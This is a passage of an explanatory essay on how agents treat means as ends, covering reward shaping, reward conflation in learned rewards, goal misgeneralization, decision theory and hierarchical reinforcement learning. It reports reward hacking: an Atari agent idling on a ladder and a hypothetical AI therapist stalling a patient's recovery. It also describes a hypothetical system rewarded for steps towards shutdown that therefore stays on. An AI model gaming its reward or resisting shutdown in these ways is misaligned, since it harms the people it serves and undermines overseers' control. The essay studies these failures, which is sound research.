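The formula works for any P, but some choices help more than others. If P is the true value function, every situation has a value of zero under the new rewards. The best action in each situation then has an expected reward of zero, and any worse action has a negative one. On the track, the checkpoint is worth 10 and the far point of the loop 9.9. Finishing gives a reward of 10 − 10 = 0, and setting off round the loop gives 0.99 × 9.9 − 10 ≈ −0.2, so a robot that considered only its next reward would finish.

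The same numbers can guide an agent optimally or mislead it, depending on how the reward uses them. An agent that receives 10 for each visit to the checkpoint will circle back to it forever. If the reward is instead the discounted change in value from each step, the agent can act optimally without looking ahead.

Designers rarely know the true value function, since finding it is the agent's task, but they can often guess. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each attempt to move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 squares, so a natural guess at a square's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. For a square eight steps away, that gives −10.

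The same scheme works for subgoals. In a second grid, the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip. If that estimate is 20 steps, each flag is worth 4. The agent can't earn the 4 twice for the same flag, because the situation records which flags it already has.

A potential-based bonus is equivalent to a stored value. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with P as its initial estimate of the value of each action. Wiewiora proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. A designer who gives such bonuses is in effect giving the agent a first guess about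 what leads where, which the agent can correct through experience.

A particular learner may not find the best policy even when the bonuses leave that policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* examines agents that learn to cross a grid while seeing only the part in front of them. With P set to minus the distance to the goal and *g* at 0.99, the agent gets a small positive bonus even for standing still or bumping into a wall, and this bonus grows with distance from the goal. The bonuses make almost no difference over a whole run. Runs stop after 324 steps, and by then the bonuses can alter the difference between two policies by at most about 8 per cent of the largest potential. But PPO, the learning method used, responds to individual payoffs and short sums of them, not to the total for the run. For some grids with lava, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*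 predicts more deaths early in training, even though walking into lava is never the best policy.

Another way to stop loops is to reward each step only once. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) uses such a rule for tasks with several stages. An agent that repeats part of a sequence without reaching a designated success state is rewarded only the first time it takes each step. Once it succeeds, it can be rewarded for those steps again. On the robot's track, a rule like this would cap the gain from the checkpoint at 1. It could still lead the robot to take a detour that loses less than 1 in other reward to reach a checkpoint off its best route, which the formula of Ng and colleagues would not do.

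### How little credit it takes

These remedies are for designers who know that they are rewarding a means. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the reward includes a little of a means' value without the designer noticing. Their three-situation example, mentioned earlier, shows that the agent can then do very badly, even though one might expect an agent that gets credit for the steps a person values to do the task much as a person would.

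They measure the leak precisely. Let *r* be the true reward and V the value function. A substitute reward conflates the two if, after rescaling it and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − *b*) × *r* + *b* × V

for some *b* above 0 and up to 1. They call *b* the degree of conflation. At *b* = 1 the agent collects the whole value of each situation as if it were a reward. The aim in their example is the highest average reward per step over an unlimited time, so V measures how much better than average an agent can expect to do, in total, from each starting point.

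The agent begins in a common situation, where the reward is 0. On each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay at the means for any number of steps or move on to the end, where the reward is a large number M. The agent goes directly from the end back to the common situation.

With M = 100 and a 0.01 chance of leaving the common situation at each step, the agent spends 100 steps there on average, then one at the means and one at the end. A round trip takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of 0.97 per step. This matches the formula in the Marklund and colleagues appendix, 0.01 × 99 / 1.02. Staying at the means averages −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

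The true rewards are 0 for the common situation, −1 for the means and 100 for the end. Their values, measured relative to that of the common situation, are 0, 97.1 and 99.0. The means is unpleasant but worth nearly as much as the end, because the long wait is already over. Mixing a little value into the rewards therefore raises the means' reward a great deal and leaves the other two almost unchanged.

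| Degree of conflation | Average substitute reward for making round trips | Average substitute reward for staying at the means | What the agent does | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | −1.00 | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.02 | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.94 | Stays at the means | −1 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 3.90 | Stays at the means | −1 |

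The switch happens at a conflation of just over 2 per cent, where the outcome goes directly from the best possible to the worst. When the prize is large and the chance of leaving is small, the threshold is roughly that chance plus 1/M.

Theorem 1 generalises this. For any degree of conflation, however slight, if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving small enough, an agent that maximises a reward with at least that much conflation will stay at the means and average −1. Because the prize and the chance of leaving are chosen after the degree of conflation, the theorem does not imply that every degree of conflation is disastrous in a given environment. In the table, a conflation of 1 per cent does no harm. The proof's assumptions are also stronger than necessary. For a conflation of 5 per cent, it assumes a prize above 3,600, but in the table a prize of 100 is enough.

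The damage comes from rewarding the agent for being at the means. If the designer rewarded changes in value instead, an agent that stayed put would earn no bonus, because its value would not change. Its average reward would be −1, as under the original rewards, and it would move on.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

Marklund and colleagues argue that a common way of learning rewards from people automatically produces such a reward, though nobody who understood the example would write one by hand. A person looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program finds the rewards that best explain many such choices. The program treats each choice as if it depended only on the rewards within the two stretches. But people also consider where each stretch ends, just as someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age.

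Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same situation. Whatever the person got in that situation cancels out, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two destinations. The program treats this as a difference in reward. Theorem 2 states that if the comparisons link all the situations and data is unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

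Theorem 3 applies this to the three-situation example. With a 0.01 chance of leaving, the agent stays at the means forever if the prize is more than about 1.01. The prize must exceed 1 to be worth the unpleasant step, so the agent fails in nearly every case where finishing is worthwhile. With longer stretches, people see more of the actual rewards, and the program learns a mixture of reward and value. That helps only if the share of value falls below the threshold, which is 2 per cent in the example when the prize is 100.

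Unlimited data is a strong assumption here. Under the theorem's model of choice, a person comparing the means with the common situation would pick the common situation about once in 10⁴² comparisons, so no real data set would be large enough to measure the gap of 97. A real program would still learn that the means is much better, which is enough to cause the problem.

The same mistake can arise when people give feedback directly. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that people often judge an action against the best one available, not by its immediate reward. A program that treats this feedback as reward can have an incentive to remain in unrewarding situations. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied a more benign case, in which the learned reward is exactly the shortfall of each action from the best action. The best policies stay the same, as one would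 expect from the potential-based formula, because the shortfall is the payoff an agent gets when P is the true value function. However, when the learned reward only approximated the shortfall, the agents did poorly in a set of test environments.

### Where the danger lies

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make slight conflation dangerous. The agent cannot often visit the highly rewarding situations, but it can often visit another situation that has a high value and a reward well below average. Changing the three-situation example shows why both properties matter. If the agent could always leave the common situation at once, it would reach the prize every third step, and even 100 per cent conflation would not keep it at the means. If it had to leave the means after one step, it could not stay there however much reward it received.

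Some video games have both properties. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) used learned rewards to train a program to play Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the program can't repeat it, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the program moves up the ladder. This fits their explanation, though one video of one game does not show how common the problem is.

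Their other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. A program that learned its reward from such sessions might get credit each time the patient abstained briefly. A cured patient would stop coming, so the program would get the most credit by never moving the patient beyond the first minute. In another example, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system gets credit for steps towards shutdown. It then has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

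Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-situation example and leave a general theorem to later work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a good guide to where to look for problems, but nobody has proved that problems arise wherever they hold.

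### Scoring means and ends together

Conflation is a form of double counting. The means in the three-situation example has a value of 97 only because a prize of 100 is likely to follow. A reward that includes 5 per cent of that value counts part of the prize at the means, then counts the prize again at the end. An agent that stays at the means receives that 5 per cent on every step without ever reaching the prize.

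Decision analysts have a rule against rewarding means in one-off decisions. Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, separates fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake within the decision, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve others. To tell them apart, an analyst asks why each objective matters. If the reason is another objective on the list, the first is a means. Means objectives are useful for thinking up options and predicting their results, but only fundamental objectives should contribute to an option's score.

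The pipeline operator who scored accidents separately from their consequences broke this rule and ranked the worse design first. If the two designs had cost the same, double counting would have doubled both scores without changing their order. The error therefore changes a choice only when the options differ in something the operator counts once, such as cost, or when they reach the same end by different routes and only some of those routes earn the extra score.

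The operator counts each accident only twice, but an agent that collects a reward on every visit can count the same expected prize any number of times. A leak of a few per cent can therefore outweigh the prize. The potential-based bonus prevents this by subtracting, when the agent leaves a state, the reward it added when the agent arrived.

### Points and chocolates

People also collect means one unit at a time. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied media, which are tokens such as points or money that people earn by effort and exchange for what they want. In one experiment, people chose between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Some were instead paid in points, 60 for the short task and 100 for the long one, which they then exchanged for the same ice creams. The points had no other use, so they should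 have made no difference, but they led more people to choose the longer task, even though people tended to prefer vanilla.

Hsee and colleagues think a medium can make an option look better than it is, an uncertain outcome look certain, or the returns on effort look steady when they are falling. Money makes the returns on Dana's work look steady. Her fortieth evening of translation in a year earns the same €120 as her first, but what she buys with it probably does her less good.

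Some of the shift could have occurred because people took 100 points as a sign of better ice cream. This explanation works less well for people who knew which flavour they liked.

A later experiment limited how much of their earnings people could use. In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues had people listen for five minutes to pleasant music, which they could interrupt with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. In the next five minutes they could eat the chocolates but not take any home. Some people earned a chocolate for every 20 bursts of noise and others for every 120. Those who earned one for every 20 collected about 11 chocolates on average and ate about 4.

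Some surplus would be sensible for people unsure how many chocolates they would want, but two other findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. People worked about as much at the high rate as at the low one, which suggests they stopped when they were tired rather than when they had enough. Limiting how much they could earn also made them happier, which should not happen if the limit took away a useful reserve. Prompting people to think about what they would do with their earnings reduced the excess, so many of them would not have kept the derived value on reflection. However, the stakes were a few minutes and some chocolate, and the experiment can't show how much people overwork for money they can save, give away or leave to their children.

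### Keys and chests

An agent can also overcollect a means that nobody has rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, but picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

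In the test mazes, the agents still opened chests, but they also went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. They sometimes tried to reach the keys they already held, which the game displayed at the edge of the screen.

During training, an agent that went for every key and one that went only for useful keys would have behaved almost identically and earned almost the same reward, so the training mazes did not favour the second. Much like the overtrained rat, the agent kept behaving in a way that had suited earlier conditions after those conditions changed. As with the rat, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the agent valued keys or had merely learned a routine of moving towards them.

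The harm was also more limited than in the three-situation example. Each key disappears once the agent picks it up, so the agent wastes time on a finite number of spare keys and cannot circle one forever. But the reward was already correct, so to prevent the waste the designers would have had to change the training mazes to make some keys useless. A related experiment in the same paper supports this remedy. Agents that had always found a coin at the far end of a level during training ran there even when the coin was elsewhere. They did so much less often if the designers had moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels.

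## Derived values under uncertainty

When an agent has to act before it knows what it will get, a derived value can mislead it even if the stored number is exactly right and nobody has turned it into a reward.

Suppose your employer is about to send you to Paris or Rome, and you have time for one language course before you leave. The posting is worth 10 to you if you learn the local language and 0 if you don't. If you know the city before the course, you learn French for Paris or Italian for Rome, and the posting is worth 10 either way. But if your employer will choose the city by tossing a coin after the course ends, whichever language you learn has an even chance of being useless, so the posting is worth only 5.

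Suppose an agent has stored "Paris 10, Rome 10" and treats both values as terminal. It values the coin toss at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If the employer adds a bonus worth 0.1 to the toss, the agent prefers the toss to a guaranteed posting, by 10.1 to 10. Judged by the agent's original ends, the toss is worth only 5.1, which is 4.9 less than a guaranteed posting.

Both stored values were correct, but the agent was wrong to average them. The Bellman equation also averages the values of possible next situations, but there the agent finds out which situation it is in before it acts again. The 10 for Paris likewise assumes that you will hear about Paris in time to learn French. An agent could avoid the mistake by storing a value for each state of its own knowledge, such as 5 for "coin toss, result unknown at enrolment", but it would then need an entry for every set of odds it might face.

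### Why the independence axiom fails

Expected utility theory rests on the independence axiom, which Machina (1982) calls the theory's key behavioural assumption in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*. Suppose you like X at least as much as Y. The axiom requires you to like a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise at least as much as one that gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise, whatever Z is. The reasoning is that Z is equally likely in both gambles, so it gives you no reason to prefer either, and in the remaining cases you would be at least as happy with X.

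Suppose you are indifferent between a certain posting to Paris and a certain posting to Rome, each worth 10. If each is mixed half and half with Rome, the first becomes a coin toss between Paris and Rome, worth 5, while the second is still a certain posting to Rome, worth 10. The independence axiom implies that the two mixtures should be equally good. The usual reasoning for the axiom fails here because the chance of Rome affects how you prepare for Paris.

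If *p* is the chance of Paris, French is worth 10*p* and Italian is worth 10(1 − *p*). The derived value of the gamble is the larger of the two. Suppose the school also offers a mixed course that makes either posting worth 6.

| Chance of Paris | Best course | Derived value | Value to an agent that has fixed "Paris 10, Rome 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Italian | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | Italian | 8 | 10 |
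| 50% | Mixed | 6 | 10 |
| 80% | French | 8 | 10 |
| 100% | French | 10 | 10 |

The value of each course changes in a straight line with the odds, and a good planner always picks the course with the highest of the three lines. The highest of several straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so a gamble that resolves only after the planner has chosen is never worth more than the average of the situations it may lead to. It is worth less than the average if no single course is best in all of them, and equal to the average if one is. For example, French is best when the chance of Paris is between 60 and 100 per cent, so an 80 per cent chance is worth 8, halfway between the value of 6 at 60 per cent and 10 at 100 per cent.

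Economists encountered this problem when studying income. People want income for what they can consume with it, so their preferences among uncertain incomes are derived, or "induced" in economists' terms. Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, studied people who must decide how much to consume before they know their income. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (Bordley, 1988) summarizes the earlier work as showing that, in such cases, the utility of a lottery differs from its expected utility.

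An example shows the size of the effect. Dana has €20,000 to live on for two years and an even chance of another €60,000 from a contract. Her utility from each year is the square root of what she spends that year. She pays no interest and can borrow against the contract once she knows she has won it. If she hears at once, she divides whatever she has equally between the years. That gives her 2 × √10,000 = 200 without the contract and 2 × √40,000 = 400 with it, or 300 on average. If she hears only after the first year, her best plan is to spend about €14,100 in that year, which gives her about 285.5 on average. Her prospects are therefore worth as much to her as a certain total of €45,000 if she hears at once, but only about €40,800 if she hears after the first year, although the sums and the odds are the same.

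*Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) and *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) study such preferences in general. They suggest that testing for internal consistency is less simple than it seemed. If an outsider applies the test to postings alone, the agent that fixed "Paris 10, Rome 10" obeys the independence axiom but loses 4.9, while an agent that works out each gamble properly breaks the axiom and loses nothing.

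A dealer also cannot use the second agent as a money pump, because the agent assigns one definite value to each gamble together with the date on which it resolves. When only French and Italian are on offer, the agent will pay up to 5 to learn the result of the toss before enrolling. An outsider who ignores the language course might think the agent was paying for nothing.

### Choices that an observer cannot see

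An outsider often cannot tell what a person has to decide while waiting for news. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, consider someone who may get a promotion in a few years. If she can save or borrow, she has an obvious reason to want the news now, but she may want it now even if she can do neither. An earlier model by Kreps and Porteus (1978) allows for people who simply prefer to know sooner. Ergin and Sarver prove that a broad class of such preferences can be represented as if the person takes some unobserved action while waiting.

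The hidden action may be thinking, as in their example of Ana and Ben, who are applying to two schools. Ana has priority at the first school and Ben at the second. If Ben ranks the second school first, Ana will go to the first school whatever she writes on her form. If he ranks the first school first, she will get whichever she prefers. She can't gain by lying in either case, so in the standard theory Ben's ranking is of no use to her. But if she finds the schools hard to compare, knowing his ranking could spare her the effort.

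This explanation could become too convenient, since anyone who violates the independence axiom could claim to have a hidden plan. But it has a testable limit, because planning can make a person dislike a gamble that resolves late but can't make her prefer a late coin toss between two equally good outcomes to getting either one for certain. To represent a preference for late news, Ergin and Sarver have to assume that a malevolent nature, rather than the person, chooses the hidden action. Planning also poorly explains choices between laboratory gambles that pay out within the hour, because there is little to plan in the meantime. Machina reported in 1982 that people systematically violate the axiom in experiments, and hidden plans probably account for only some of those violations.

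### Small worlds

The posting example goes wrong partly because "posted to Paris" is too short a description of an outcome. If the description includes the language you learned, there are four outcomes. Paris with French and Rome with Italian are worth 10, the other two are worth 0, and these values don't depend on the odds. Expected utility then works again. But these outcomes are derived too, since French is useful in Paris only because of what you will do with it there. An agent that kept extending the description would end up facing Savage's grand decision about how to live.

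In 1954, Savage analyzed small worlds by treating each outcome in a simplified problem as an act in a larger one. In one of his examples, a person must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic without knowing where it will be. Owning the racket looks like an outcome, but it has a different value at a tennis court than on a beach.

The condition for a safe simplification can be written down. Suppose a plan gives the agent outcome X₁ if event E₁ happens, X₂ if E₂ happens, and so on. The full problem assigns the plan the value

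Σ P(E*ᵢ*) × U(X*ᵢ* given E*ᵢ*)

and the simplified problem assigns it

Σ P(E*ᵢ*) × *u*(X*ᵢ*)

The two agree for every plan if each outcome is worth the same whichever event brings it about and stands for a fixed course of action. The racket fails the first condition. "Posted to Paris" fails the second when the agent chooses its language course based on the odds.

An agent's choices in a simplified problem can look consistent even when the problem violates the first condition. Suppose Dana thinks a regular client is as likely to leave as to stay, and an extra euro would do her twice as much good if the client left. For small sums, she is indifferent between a ticket that pays €10 if the client leaves and one that pays €20 if the client stays. An observer who treats euros as the outcomes would conclude that she gives the client a two-thirds chance of leaving. Her bets could satisfy all of Savage's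 postulates and the observer would still be wrong.

Savage called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm, and used "real microcosm" for one whose probabilities match those of the full problem. Dana's bets are sensible, because she wants more money in the event where she will need it more. But the figure of two thirds could mislead her or anyone else who uses it for a different purpose, such as deciding how soon to train a replacement for the client's usual translator. An agent that treats the value of a means as fixed may have to distort its apparent beliefs to make the right choices.

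### Desirability without basic outcomes

Savage's theory starts from outcomes whose worth is settled before any probabilities come in. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does without them. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, an agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions, and the desirability D(X) measures how welcome it would be to learn that X is true. If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one of them has some probability, then

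D(X or Y) = [P(X) × D(X) + P(Y) × D(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The desirability of a whole is therefore the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose you have learned French and the coin is still in the air. Paris has a desirability of 10 and Rome has a desirability of 0, so "Paris or Rome" has a desirability of 5.

The 10 for Paris can also be an average. There might be a 60 per cent chance of a flat near the office, which would make Paris worth 12, and a 40 per cent chance of a flat far away, which would make it worth 7. The average is then 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10. The 12 could be split further according to whether the neighbours are noisy, and the theory doesn't require the splitting ever to stop.

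In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the value of giving your sister penicillin and the value of her survival are both desirabilities of propositions, which weakens Yudkowsky's charge that putting a derived value in a utility function is a type error. But the agent can't fix the value of giving the drug, because it is a probability-weighted average and has to change whenever the probabilities do. Likewise, Paris has a desirability of 10 only while you speak French or can still expect to learn it. An agent that keeps the old number after the probabilities change is making an updating error rather than a type error.

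### Demski's case against utility functions

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses this theory to argue that a rational agent needs no basic level of value. The paper argues against a view Demski calls reductive utility, which combines three assumptions: a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function that gives each such world a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Under this view, an agent that cared about beauty would need a utility function that could identify beauty in a description of particles.

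Demski argues that one can reject all three assumptions and remain an orthodox Bayesian, someone who reasons with probabilities and expected values. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, a world would be an event so specific that it settles everything, and no such event has to exist. The agent can start from whatever it can think about, so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The values it assigns to events must follow the averaging rule, but it doesn't have to derive them from the values of worlds.

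His argument against the third assumption uses a button that gives you a utility of 10 if you press it on any day and −10 if you never do. A string of digits can represent a complete history, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day you press. A program can work out the utility of 0001... by reading until it finds the 1. If the string is all zeros, the program never stops, because any finite run of zeros could still be followed by a 1. So no program can calculate this utility function for every history, even though the preference is easy to understand.

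An agent can still calculate what it expects. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that it will never press the button, 0.4 that it will first press on day 1, 0.2 on day 2, 0.1 on day 3, and so on, halving each day. Its initial expectation is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to two thirds and the expectation falls to 3.3. After two days the expectation is 0, and after three it is −3.3. The agent never has to evaluate an endless history. Pressing immediately is worth 10, so it would press immediately.

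Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It lets an agent revise its expectations however it likes, as long as they are not too easy to exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This is a demanding test of consistency, but Demski concedes that if waiting had some real benefit, an agent that passed the test might put off pressing the button forever, which is the worst available result, while still believing that it would eventually press it. He regards this belief as coherent but fallible.

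A review posted beneath Demski's essay agrees that tying values to fundamental physics is a problem, since an agent's theory of physics may change. But the reviewer thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory gives only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how observations should change their desirability. The reviewer also thinks the problem doesn't rule out utility functions. A utility function could be defined over people or diamonds from the start, and the agent could later learn about particles as a more detailed account of how people and diamonds behave.

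The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no computer can calculate. With such a function, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n* and never pressing it is worth −10, pressing a day later is always better, so no day is best. Expected utility can also be impossible to calculate. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down at step *n* if the program halts at that step. A program can calculate the chance of any finite sequence of these events, but not the chance that the button ever goes down. In the discussion, Demski replied that he wanted to allow every coherent preference so as not to exclude any that people have, and that an agent with no best policy can aim to keep its losses within a limit.

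The objection about physics does not refute the central point, because the reviewer's utility function over people still stops at a level that somebody chose, with much unexamined detail beneath it. The objections about computation are stronger against Demski's button than against his denial of a basic level, because someone could give up preferences about endless histories and still value events directly.

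Another difficulty is that something can be desirable without having derived value. Suppose a client orders champagne for the office only when it has signed a large contract with Dana. For Dana, "the client has champagne" is excellent news, but sending a bottle wouldn't help her get the contract. The champagne is a sign of the contract and not a means to it, so its high desirability gives it no derived value. An agent therefore can't use the averaging rule alone to work out which desirable things are worth producing. Joyce (1999) explains in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that Bolker's theorem supports evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, had long lacked an adequate theorem of its own.

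### Gambles valued one at a time

The worth of a means can also depend on what else the agent holds. Economists say that a person brackets narrowly if she makes each decision without regard to the others she faces. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, studied how much this can cost, using a problem that Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981. Participants saw two decisions on the same sheet and knew that both would count:

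- Choose A, a certain gain of £2.40, or B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining £10.
- Choose C, a certain loss of £7.50, or D, a 75 per cent chance of losing £10.

Many people are cautious about gains and take A, but gamble to avoid a loss and take D. Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give the same chances of gaining £2.50 or losing £7.50, so each outcome is 10p better.

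B and C together dominate A and D, though in a slightly weaker sense than in the loyalty-points example. B and D depend on separate random draws, so a person who chose A and D might get lucky with D when B would have paid nothing. But B and C offer at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose them when comparing the combinations.

When real money was at stake, 28 per cent of 53 participants chose A and D. None of another 45 people did when they saw the four combinations with the sums already added up. Presenting the choices separately therefore explains the mistake better than a preference for A and D could. A survey of the general US population posed more problems of this kind, with larger, hypothetical sums.

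| Problem | Average amount given up | Dominated pair, separate decisions | Dominated pair, combinations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, laboratory, real money | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
| Original, survey | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Gamble of −$500 or +$600, paired with a loss | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| Gamble of $1,000 or $2,100, paired with a loss | $50 | 50% | Not tested |
| Gamble of $100 or $1,600, paired with a loss | $75 | 40% | 3% |

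The 29 per cent in the third problem can't come from bracketing, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for it. They also estimate that people made about 89 per cent of decisions with narrow brackets, but to do so they assume that everyone has the same underlying preferences. The direct comparisons in the table are stronger evidence. However, the survey used imaginary sums and the real loss was 10p, so the experiments can't show how much people lose this way in ordinary life.

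The theoretical result applies far beyond people who are cautious about gains and reckless about losses. The risk premium of a gamble is its expected value minus the certain sum that the agent finds equally good. If adding the same amount to every payoff in a gamble changes its risk premium by more than some amount *d*, there is a pair of independent decisions in which a narrow bracketer gives up *d* and gets nothing in return.

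The proof works by selling the agent safety where she overpays for it. Suppose Dana would give up to €30 of expected value to avoid a gamble G, but only up to €10 to avoid the same gamble with €1,000 added to each payoff. Offered G or a certain sum €29 below its expected value, she takes the certain sum. Then, offered the improved gamble or a certain sum €11 below that gamble's expected value, she gambles. She now has one gamble and has paid €29 to avoid the other. If she had reversed both choices, she would have had the same risk and paid only €11, so she has lost €18 unnecessarily. Prices closer to €30 and €10 would raise her loss to nearly €20. In the Tversky and Kahneman problem, D is B with £10 subtracted from each payoff.

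Among expected utility maximizers, only those with constant absolute risk aversion can bracket narrowly without choosing dominated combinations of gambles. Their risk premium for a gamble stays the same however much they gain or lose elsewhere, so someone who rejected a €100 bet when poor would also reject it as a millionaire. Economists generally agree that this does not describe people best, though Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that estimates of risk attitudes depend on what researchers assume about bracketing. Constant absolute risk aversion is also enough only when the gambles are independent; if they are correlated, a narrow bracketer must be risk-neutral to be sure of avoiding dominated combinations.

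An agent that only partly considers its gambles together can still make dominated choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider an agent that gives some weight to its total winnings and the rest to each gamble by itself, using the same utility function for both. Unless that function has constant absolute risk aversion, they can construct a pair of decisions in which the agent's choices combine to give a dominated result, however small the weight on separate gambles. This shows only that such pairs exist, and the agent may never face one.

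Within any single decision, a narrow bracketer may rank all the options consistently and never choose a dominated one. She goes wrong because she evaluates each gamble as if she held nothing else. In the original problem, which had four combinations of choices, showing people those combinations largely eliminated the mistake. Twenty two-way decisions would produce more than a million combinations, and the economist Modibo Camara has used this difficulty to explain why an agent with limited computing power might bracket narrowly.

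## Pursuing subgoals separately

Considering gambles one at a time saves effort but can produce dominated combinations. An agent can also divide a single plan by assigning each subgoal to a part of itself, such as a department or a subroutine, which pursues that subgoal as if nothing else mattered. The part then treats a derived value as terminal, even if the agent as a whole does not.

### The nearer door

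Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, worked out what an agent loses by pursuing subgoals separately. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer splits a task into subtasks and gives each one a rule for when it ends. The agent then learns how to carry out each subtask. MAXQ also splits the value of a situation into the reward the agent can expect during the current subtask and the reward it can expect afterwards.

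In one example, a taxi is one square away from its passenger. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. Fetching the passenger takes two actions and delivering takes eight, so the situation is worth −2 + (20 − 8) = 10. Splitting the value this way counts each reward only once. The problem comes from how the program chooses actions within a subtask.

Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. One subtask is to leave the left room and the other is to reach the goal. The programmer treats both doors as equally good exits, so the robot takes the nearer one. If it starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper, it leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal in 8 moves,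 although the route through the upper door takes only 6.

Dietterich calls a plan recursively optimal if it does each subtask in the best way for that subtask, given how it does the subtasks below it. A plan is hierarchically optimal if it gets the highest total of any plan the division into subtasks allows. The robot's plan is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, so it passes the test of internal consistency within each room but fails the test of fidelity over the whole trip.

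Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because the agent can then solve a subtask once and reuse the solution anywhere. If the goal moved to the bottom of the right room, the lower door would become the better one, and a robot seeking the best overall plan would have to relearn how to leave the left room, while one that takes the nearest door would not. The subtask can also ignore most of the world. In the taxi problem, driving to a given square is the same task with or without a passenger. Using simplifications like these, MAXQ stores 632 values where ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000.

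MAXQ stores fewer values only when its subtasks can ignore some details of the state. In a large maze where every detail of the robot's position mattered, MAXQ needed 52,043 values, while ordinary Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704, but MAXQ still learned about ten times faster.

A careless rule for ending a subtask can cause an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer ends the right room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room, whose subtask sends it out again, and the cycle repeats forever. Unlike the robot that circled a checkpoint for its reward, this one gains nothing by looping, even though each subtask ends successfully every time. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid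 in more complex problems.

### Valuing the exits

The robot avoids the detour if the programmer scores each door at the true value of standing there, −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. From the robot's starting square, the upper door then totals −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower −2 − 6 = −8. But those scores come from the value function for the whole problem, which the agent was meant to avoid computing by dividing the problem into subtasks.

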